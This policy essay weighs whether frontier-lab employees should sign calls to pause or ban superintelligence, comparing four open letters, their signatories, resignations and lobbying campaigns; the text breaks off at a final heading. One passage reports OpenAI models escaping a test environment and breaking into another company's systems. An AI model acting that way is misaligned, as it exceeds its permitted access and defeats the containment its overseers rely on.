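# Should safety-concerned employees of frontier AI labs sign public calls to pause or ban superintelligence?

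## The public statements and the lab employees who signed them

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and employees of AI companies have published open letters about the dangers of advanced AI. Some call for a halt to some AI development. Others ask only for acknowledgement of the risk, or for preparations in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Very few employees of frontier AI labs have signed a call for a halt, but more than a thousand have signed a request for preparations.

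That is harder to explain because some of the employees plainly do not think the danger is small. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned publicly after three years of research into training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Two people still at Anthropic backed parts of the accusation. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put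 the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

Ten months before Coxon resigned, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had organised a call to prohibit superintelligence, counted fifteen current employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who had signed it.

Those three companies, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are the main frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but Fortune (2025) reported that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are all pursuing it. The route to it that most worries people inside the labs is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over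 designing and training their successors. Each generation may then produce the next faster than human researchers could.

### The FLI pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates its first letter to 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The press covered it a week later, mostly because Elon Musk had signed it, as the headline of Perrigo (2023), *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, suggests. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (FLI, 2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs would not agree to one quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The labs would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, while other AI research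 could continue.

The drafters also quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point the most advanced efforts might need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used to create new models. They responded in the letter, "We agree. That point is now."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that FLI's letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Nine days after the letter's date, FLI counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signers. The total eventually passed 31,000, but only a handful were researchers at the labs. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, signed, but she was also a co-founder of FLI, so her signature is weak evidence of wider support at DeepMind. TIME noted two months later that the most powerful people at the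 top of AI companies had not signed.

For a few hours, the head of OpenAI appeared to have signed a call for his own company to pause. Sam Altman's name was near the top of an early version of the list of signatories to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter, next to that of Bill Gates. Anthony Aguirre of FLI confirmed to Pirate Wires, for *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them. Forgers also added Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and an open opponent of the letter, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. FLI explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that somebody had shared the letter on social media before its embargo ended and that others had then maliciously added names.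 FLI tightened its checks afterwards.

According to the same FAQ, FLI's staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several nonprofits, and everybody else first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. FLI was therefore asking the labs' employees to endorse an outsider's demand on their employers. FLI also said it believed the labs' leaders would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going. Three years later, over a thousand lab employees signed a statement that described this pressure in much the same way.

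### The CAIS statement, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement of 22 words. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

This time Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three labs, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. So did Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and much of OpenAI's senior staff at the time, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, chief technology officer Mira Murati, and co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim also signed. TIME noted that no Meta employees were on the list.

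The main change in two months was in what signing committed anyone to. The CAIS statement contains no pause, no law and no limit on what a company may train, so a lab could sign it and start its next training run the same day without contradicting itself. CAIS had the more modest aim of creating common knowledge, meaning a fact that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, so that people can act on it together. Before May 2023, a researcher who took extinction seriously could suspect that the boss did too, and the statement put this in writing.

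Lab employees wrote or signed other letters over the next two years, notably the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, which called for staff to be able to raise risk concerns without retaliation, and a letter supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Neither letter called for a halt to AI development.

### The FLI superintelligence statement, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made another public demand on 22 October 2025, this time about superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

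How much this statement asks for depends on how far off one thinks superintelligence is. In the press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell, who signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry whose own developers speak of extinction. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, placed it between the two letters of 2023, as more prescriptive than the CAIS sentence but without a call to pause now or to stop building ordinary AI. On that reading, a person who expects no superintelligence for years could sign without wanting anything to change this year. But an employee of a lab that is trying to build superintelligence would be calling for a prohibition on the employer's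 stated goal.

The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 signatures within weeks, and later totals on the institute's pages range from 71,390 to 134,015. The signers span an unusually wide political range, including both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

Few lab employees signed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted six current staff members from Anthropic, four from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind among the signatories, but no corporate leaders from those three companies and no one from Meta or xAI. The only company head in FLI's comparison who had signed was Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer z.AI. Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed notable people who had not signed, including Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk, although Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter.

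FLI's count of fifteen lab signers may be too low, but the true figure is unlikely to be several times higher, because FLI organised the statement and had every reason to find as many as it could. On launch day, SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) mentioned only two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, while FLI later found ten. The others most likely signed in the following weeks, since the whole list was growing fast. FLI's newsletter says AI researchers from Meta signed, but its count includes none, perhaps because the newsletter included former staff. The count could also have missed employees who signed without naming an employer.

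### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

The fourth statement, which came from inside the labs, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says the labs believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The signers see a real risk that capabilities would then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say that society may need the option to buy time, but that no company or country can easily slow down alone and there is no way to slow everyone at once. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

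That request does not require anyone to slow down, now or on any stated date. Some coverage blurred this. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opened by saying that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, was more exact, and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause." That is too sweeping, because colleagues who oppose stopping signed the same text as people who are open to a slowdown or a ban. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside the signature that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban might be urgently needed before long.

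Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave the launch-day total in the headline. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the list made that evening, breaks it down:

| Employer | Signatories, 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |
| Total | 1,134 |

Of these, 867 gave their names, Coxon and Hubinger among them, and 267, nearly a quarter, are listed only as "Anonymous" with an employer. The total rose to more than 1,290 within days, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and Nolan put it above 1,300 in September.

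The signers are numerous, but they are a minority at every lab. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask, who searched the list for each company's name on the evening of the launch and divided by the number of employees on LinkedIn. Trask got 546 of 5,567 at Anthropic (9.8 percent), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 of 10,219 at Google DeepMind (1.9 percent), or about 4 percent of the three together. These numbers are rough. LinkedIn headcounts depend on who keeps a profile up to date, and they include sales and recruiting staff as well as researchers. The Google figure is probably too high for DeepMind, because the signers listed under "Google" include people from its cloud and hardware businesses, while the denominator appears to cover DeepMind alone. The percentages also don't measure opposition, since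 many of the other 96 percent may not have seen the page by that evening.

Senior people signed at a much higher rate than that. Anthropic's signers included Dario Amodei and the co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Altman and Hassabis, who had both signed the CAIS sentence, are not among the names at the top of the page. Neither was hostile to the idea. Hassabis had recently proposed an international standards body for new models, and Altman said in a podcast interview on launch day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

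Altman did not sign the petition, but he told reporters on Capitol Hill the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI had publicly endorsed the petition's aim on launch day, but said the need for pacing might come "at some point in the future". Anthropic was more direct, saying "We support this petition". It had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, and Axios described it as the first frontier lab to do so.

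These endorsements affect how much can be inferred from a signature. An employee who signed the FLI superintelligence statement was publicly opposing the company's goal, whereas an employee of Anthropic or OpenAI who signed *Pacing the Frontier* was agreeing with the company. Google's position was less clear because it did not immediately respond to CNN. Meta declined to comment, but the Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a rebuttal on launch day, arguing that talk of AI doom and centralised control was the greater danger. Sixty-two Meta employees had signed by that evening, although most of them may not have known Zuckerberg's view when they did. thezvi observed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

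### Requests and signatures compared

| Statement | Request | Signatures from the labs |
|---|---|---|
| FLI pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | A handful of researchers; no lab heads |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with many senior staff |
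| FLI superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | 15 current staff at the three labs; no leaders |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools to pace automated AI development | 1,134 at launch, including Anthropic's chief executive; later over 1,300 |

People at the labs have tended to sign weaker requests in greater numbers. The pattern is clearest among leaders, who signed neither of the FLI texts. It is less clear among ordinary employees, far fewer of whom signed the CAIS sentence than *Pacing the Frontier*, even though the CAIS sentence is the weaker request. But CAIS was collecting notable names, about 350 in all when the sentence was released, and was not canvassing whole workforces.

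The wording alone cannot explain why more lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It was a petition for employees of AI companies, with identity checks and the option to stay anonymous. FLI's statements were open to everyone, and a lab researcher who signed one joined a list of celebrities and politicians. The labs were also much smaller in 2023. By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its code, so automated AI research, which was speculative when the pause letter came out, had become part of the signers' regular work. OpenAI had also disclosed a security incident seven days before the petition's launch, and two employers backed the petition. Any of these could have raised the count, and four statements are too few to separate their effects.

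In 2025 Dean Ball, a policy writer, attacked the FLI superintelligence statement as counterproductive. Ball singled out its "until proven safe" condition, which Ball thought would stop existing research in practice. In July 2026 Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, explaining that it might or might not become necessary to slow AI down, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for how. Ball's employer and the state of the technology had changed by then, but the 2026 text also does not contain the condition Ball had singled out.

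## The case for signing

Tens of thousands of people signed the FLI superintelligence statement, and about fifteen of them worked at the three main labs. Supporters of such calls particularly want more lab employees to sign, because outsiders can infer more from their signatures than from other people's.

A legislator has more reason to believe that advanced AI might kill everyone when the warning comes from an OpenAI researcher than when it comes from a longtime critic of technology companies. The critic might give the same warning whether or not the danger was real. The researcher has shares, colleagues and a career that all give reasons to keep quiet, and has probably seen models that the public has not. If that researcher still asks governments to prohibit what OpenAI is trying to build, the most likely explanation is sincere belief. The researcher may be sincere and still be wrong, so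 the request is only indirect evidence of danger.

The main rival explanation is marketing, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. The company may also hope for rules that keep smaller competitors out. O'Callahan (2026), a signer, responded to both suspicions in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* by vouching for the sincerity of every fellow signer O'Callahan knew. O'Callahan suspected that people look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signers really thought things were this serious, and wrote that they do think so and that it is disturbing.

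A sceptic has no particular reason to take a signer's word for that, and the endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI make a signature on *Pacing the Frontier* weaker evidence that the signer is sincere. A call to prohibit superintelligence is much harder to mistake for advertising, because a ban would stop the companies from building the product.

Signatures that an employer endorses can still show that people at competing companies are willing to ask for the same thing. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced a chart on which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now writes forecasts about AI, had raised his odds of a good outcome, largely because the petition had shown this willingness.

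Campaigners for a ban also care about exactly what insiders say. An official who hears only that lab staff think AI is dangerous may conclude that safety teams need more money, or that the most careful company should win the race. Neither conclusion follows if those staff say they would rather every lab stopped, including their own. Saying so is less disloyal than it sounds, because a rule that binds every competitor hurts their employer less than the voluntary restraint that safety staff already argue for in internal meetings.

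### Silence and the cost of going first

Employees who say nothing also affect what outsiders believe. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a joint work stoppage, suggests that the public may take researchers' continued work as a sign that the risks cannot be severe. This is a hypothesis, not a survey result, but the inference is natural. Inside a company, if most of a team would welcome a halt but nobody says so, each member may conclude that the others disagree and so keep quiet.

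Lab employees have used this reasoning themselves. In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept military uses that Anthropic had refused. Staff at both companies wrote an open letter accusing the Pentagon of exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand," as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

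The same logic applies to the labs' leaders, several of whom have said they would slow down if they could. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* asks employees to press them to put that in writing, so that it is harder for any of them to say that coordination will never happen.

Signing early puts an employee's standing at work at risk, though, and that can keep everyone silent. In an invented example, an employee expects to lose c = 10 units of standing if she signs alone. Joint success, in which enough colleagues sign and the company changes course, would be worth B = 200 units to her. She signs only if p × B exceeds c, where p is the chance that signing leads to that success. She puts the chance that enough colleagues join at 10 percent and the chance that the company then changes course at 20 percent, so p is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Since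 p × B is only 4, she doesn't sign. If a thousand colleagues make the same estimates, none of them signs, even though signing together would give each an expected benefit of 0.2 × 200 = 40 for a loss of 10.

Suppose instead that she can pledge to sign once N colleagues, say 100, have made the same pledge. If too few do, nobody learns her name and she loses nothing. She risks a loss only in the 10 percent of cases in which enough people join, which cuts her expected loss from 10 to 1. Her expected benefit is still 4, so she pledges.

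In general, if q is the chance that enough colleagues join and s is the chance that a joint call then succeeds, someone signing alone needs q × s × B to exceed c. Someone pledging needs q × s × B to exceed q × c, which simplifies to s × B > c. She no longer has to weigh whether enough colleagues will join, only whether a joint call would work. Her colleagues face the same easier choice, so more of them should pledge, which raises q.

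The example's assumptions favor the pledge. It treats the whole joint success as her doing, but if 150 colleagues have already pledged, the call will go ahead without her and she gains little by adding her name. It also assumes that the pledges stay secret until the required number is reached.

The work-stoppage proposal shows how hard that secrecy would be to maintain. Each participant would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab promised the same. Organisers would check each person's employment, keep the names confidential, and publish only a running count for each unnamed company. According to the proposal itself, there is probably no way to verify a work email address without some risk that the employer notices. Stopping work is also a much bigger commitment than signing a letter. Someone on a US H-1B work visa who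 lost their job over the stoppage would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. But a public count of people willing to take that risk might impress a government more than another letter would, even if the stoppage never happened.

*Pacing the Frontier* let employees sign anonymously, which is simpler than a pledge that eventually publishes the names but does less to create common knowledge. An anonymous signature adds to the total, but employees can't learn from it which colleagues agree with them.

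The text of a statement can also include a condition. One person who replied to the appeal to company heads pointed out that people feel hypocritical calling for a prohibition while continuing the work it would prohibit. This person wanted the FLI superintelligence statement to make explicit that any implied commitment applies only if the world succeeds in coordinating. An employee could then sign and keep training models without contradiction.

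Campaigners made much of the case for signing when they privately circulated a short statement in favour of a ban and answered people who agreed with it but would not sign. They thought a simple sentence with many signatures would stay useful for years, as the CAIS statement has, and would be ready if a disaster suddenly made politicians receptive. But they were writing mostly for safety researchers outside the frontier labs, who have less to lose by signing and a weaker claim to inside knowledge. A lab employee's signature is therefore both riskier to give and more valuable.

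### Demands that go further

PauseAI, a protest movement, has directed its best-known demands at chief executives rather than their staff. PauseAI (2026) reports that more than 300 people marched in February 2026 from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta to demand that the companies' heads publicly support a pause. For a July march in San Francisco, Trazzi announced a demand that each company commit to stop developing more powerful models if every other major developer, including those in China, does the same. This demand has the same structure as the employee's pledge, except that it depends on other companies rather than on colleagues.

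Other appeals go directly to employees. Michaël Trazzi, on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, called on its employees and managers to do everything they could to stop the AI race. Some campaigners ask staff to say publicly that they would prefer a coordinated stop, and to press their employers to let colleagues say so too. They want the wider AI safety community to admire people who join a lab and speak out, and to distrust the motives of those who join and keep quiet.

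Holly Elmore of PauseAI US goes further and says it is wrong to work for the AI companies at all. The international PauseAI organisation has withdrawn its endorsement of the American group's leadership, objecting to attacks on people's character. *Do you work at an AI lab?* advises employees to quit. It tells them that no contract can force them to stay, that they will easily find other work (perhaps for less pay), and that the public will later regard them as early heroes. The prediction about heroism is a guess, and not everyone will easily find other work.

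Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, wished the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had signed something blunter. In a clause-by-clause review, which thezvi quotes at length, he calls the statement progress and praises its clear warning about automated research, but accuses it of "softpedaling". The statement opens with the claim that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed. Soares wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

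His sharpest criticism was of the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected ordinary readers would think of AI models breaking out of test environments, while many signers had in mind machines that replace humanity. He also thought mentioning "security measures" and "oversight" made the problem sound solvable by familiar methods. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

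thezvi preferred that wording too, but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures and that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. That may well be right about the number of names. But ambiguity has a price if the aim is common knowledge, because a sentence that people can read in two ways makes only the milder reading common. Signers could get round this by adding a comment of their own, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI did. Penington used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder. Only 70 of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list of *Pacing the Frontier* left a public comment.

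### Resignation as a warning

An employee who resigns in protest gives up more than one who signs, and doesn't have to agree on a text with anyone. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligent systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned the month before because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for human-level AI, left that October and said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready.

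Some departures since then have been over issues other than superintelligence. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported two departures in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a public letter, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate its users.

Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 comes closest to the ideal case of someone speaking against their own interest. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. According to Nolan, Anthropic might be valued at close to $2 trillion when it listed its shares. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as publicly.

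The Anthropic researcher who resigned said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to get there first because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that the researcher did not call the safety work at either company fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure it was under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would cut corners later. His resignation is therefore evidence of how one insider judged where Anthropic was heading, not of particular wrongdoing.

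Coxon urged other researchers to "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning. Two of his former colleagues soon came close to making such a call. Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and that progress towards one was not clearly on course. But he also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that researchers only have methods that nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

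This sequence fits the idea that each person who speaks out makes it easier for the next. But it is only one example, and two team leaders at the lab that talks most openly about extinction are hardly typical employees. Neither of them called for a ban.

A warning can reach a huge audience, and even win the chief executive's agreement, without changing what the company does next. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Dario Amodei responded that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but he then published a plan for Anthropic to go on building. Altman had responded to Leike in much the same way in 2024, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) described a less friendly pattern at technology companies, in which staff speak out and management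 dissolves their team while declaring its work to be everyone's responsibility.

### Two campaigns and their results

The case for signing also depends on whether insiders' public statements change decisions. Two campaigns offer a rough test of this, although neither asked for a halt to AI development.

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. On 9 September current and former employees of those companies, and of Anthropic and xAI, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support of the bill. There were at least 113 signatories, according to Longterm Wiki. Many were disagreeing with their current or former employer, and such signatures should carry the most weight. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting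 that it covered only the largest models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. In the meantime, he had commissioned an expert report, which the bill's sponsor drew on, and the new law dropped much of what the companies had disliked. The letter may have helped keep attention on the subject, but the known sequence of events would look much the same if nobody had sent it.

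The dispute over OpenAI's structure ended better for the insiders, though they had already left the company. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business and hold shares in it instead. In April 2025 twelve former employees submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that OpenAI had relied on it to recruit staff. Later that month about ten former employees joined law professors, AI researchers and others in an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

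On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. When the company completed its restructuring in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits. The former employees had kept nonprofit control, the feature they cared about most, at least formally, but had not stopped the conversion.

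OpenAI attributed its change of mind to discussions with civic leaders and with the two attorneys general, who had legal authority over the nonprofit's assets and could have gone to court. Musk was already suing, and a coalition of California charities had been lobbying against the plan for months. Unlike Musk and the charities, the former employees could say what OpenAI had told its own recruits. This plausibly strengthened the case before the attorneys general, though there is no way to tell whether the outcome would have been different without it.

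When the former employees spoke up about the restructuring, regulators who could block it were already examining it. The decision on SB 1047, by contrast, lay with one governor, whom large companies were lobbying to veto the bill. This difference probably mattered more than the number of signatures, since the campaign over the restructuring got results with far fewer insiders.

Readers of thezvi's post on the petition disagreed about what this sort of pressure can achieve. One who sometimes speaks to policymakers said credible public statements give them cover to act. Another thought employee letters work when they put pressure on management, and cited the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return after OpenAI's board fired him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it and threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. No public call for a pause has included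 a similar threat to withdraw labour the company depends on. Such a threat will weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, and thezvi expects lab employees to lose their leverage over time. On that view, an employee who plans to speak out eventually has a reason to do it soon.

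## The case for declining or signing something narrower

An employee can want the race to superintelligence to stop and still have honest reasons not to sign a public call for that. Some employees dislike the wording or timing. Others expect rivals to take the lead if their own company slows down, or think they can do more good by keeping their influence at work. The strength of these reasons depends a lot on the statement. For example, the concern about rivals is a good argument against asking one company to pause, but a much weaker one against asking governments to stop all of them.

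### Objections to the wording

Dean Ball objected to more than the "until proven safe" condition in the FLI superintelligence statement. According to thezvi, Ball argued that any version concrete enough to enforce "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless there was worldwide coordination, which would require a global body with the power to stop everyone. Ball seems to have thought that worse. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

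The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can agree on a goal first and work out specific plans once they know how many of them care. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, pointed to child labour, which reformers rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that such restrictions are far easier to implement. That seems right, since an inspector can recognise a child in a factory, but nobody can say in advance exactly which training run will produce superintelligence.

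Published designs for a prohibition make the terms less vague. Under one, governments would forbid AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose, but powerful tools would stay legal. Such designs usually cap computing power, because the data centres that train frontier models are hard to hide. But better training methods get more capability out of the same computing power, so somebody would have to keep lowering the cap and inspecting data centres in every country that has them. That is close to the apparatus that alarmed Ball, and the designs are clearer about what a ban would cover than about who could safely enforce it.

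People also ask how a ban would end. The campaigners who privately circulated a short statement supporting one often heard this question. They answered that no law is permanent, and that they wanted a ban about as hard to reverse as those on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals. They said governments would lift it once scientists and the public had changed their minds, but conceded that this can take too long, as some think it has with nuclear power.

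The FLI superintelligence statement includes conditions for lifting the prohibition, and those also drew complaints. A reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met them. Ball said he would not have objected to a text reading simply "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed the drafters added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

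No single sentence will suit everyone, so an employee has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. The campaigners accepted that people should not sign a statement that misrepresents their views. A preference for different wording is a weaker reason not to sign. Nate Soares would have written the FLI text differently, but signed it to avoid quarrelling over small differences. One critic of the private campaign suggested asking researchers what they would sign before writing the sentence. That is probably the better method for lab employees, though it tends to produce milder sentences.

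### Backlash and political capital

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz declined to sign the FLI pause letter in 2023 but was glad that it existed. By 2025 he thought he had been wrong to be glad, because the letter had weakened the CAIS statement that followed it. For years afterwards, opponents also used the letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if all of them wanted an immediate pause.

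Mowshowitz's view deserves some weight because he sympathises with the worries behind the pause letter. Still, the heads of three frontier labs signed the CAIS statement only two months after the letter, so any early damage was limited, and opponents might have found another way to attack people. Although Mowshowitz had concluded that the pause letter was a mistake, he signed the FLI superintelligence statement in 2025, so he evidently didn't think people should stop signing public statements.

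In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gives a different reason for thinking that 2023 was too early. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

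The pause letter contained an answer to Amodei's question, which was safety protocols that outsiders would audit, and letting in outside evaluators is now the first step of his own plan. Even if his argument was right about 2023, he no longer thinks it applies, so an employee who held back because of it would need another reason.

Another worry is that the AI safety community has limited political capital and should save it for a crisis, when politicians will listen. The campaigners replied that a crisis only helps people who have prepared for it, and that staying silent until then lets opponents call a ban a fringe view. The worry applies more to a lobbyist, who has to ask the same officials for something every month, than to a researcher who may never meet one.

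Ball has also warned that pushing too hard can turn people against AI safety for partisan reasons. Mowshowitz valued the warning but refused to conclude that people should keep quiet and work only on small improvements.

### Competition between labs

If Anthropic alone stopped training, its rivals could carry on. Downes (2026), commenting on Amodei's essay, reports the company's argument that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

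This argument doesn't count against signing, because neither FLI text asks a single lab to stop alone. A critic has to argue instead that a prohibition would fail, most likely because China or some other country would ignore it. In November, Amodei (2026) argued this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

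*Pacing the Frontier* avoids the dispute by asking for the tools that a slowdown would need. Signers interpreted it differently in their comments. Leo Gao wanted the race slowed, and added that no actor would stop unilaterally. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, referred only to a "possible need" for coordination, and hoped labs would start designing the mechanisms before the US government got involved. Matthew Rahtz of Google asked for "much, much better coordination". Shengjia Zhao of Meta called for responsibility and thoughtfulness, and did not mention slowing down.

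Someone who opposes stopping now can sign this statement without contradicting themselves. The option to slow down is worth having even if it will probably go unused, as long as creating it has few downsides and nobody uses it needlessly. The statement's weakness is that it sets no deadline for the work on tools. Governments could study verification for years while the labs automate their research, and nothing in the text would prevent this. A signer who thinks the danger is close can also sign a stronger statement.

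#### The leaders' proposals

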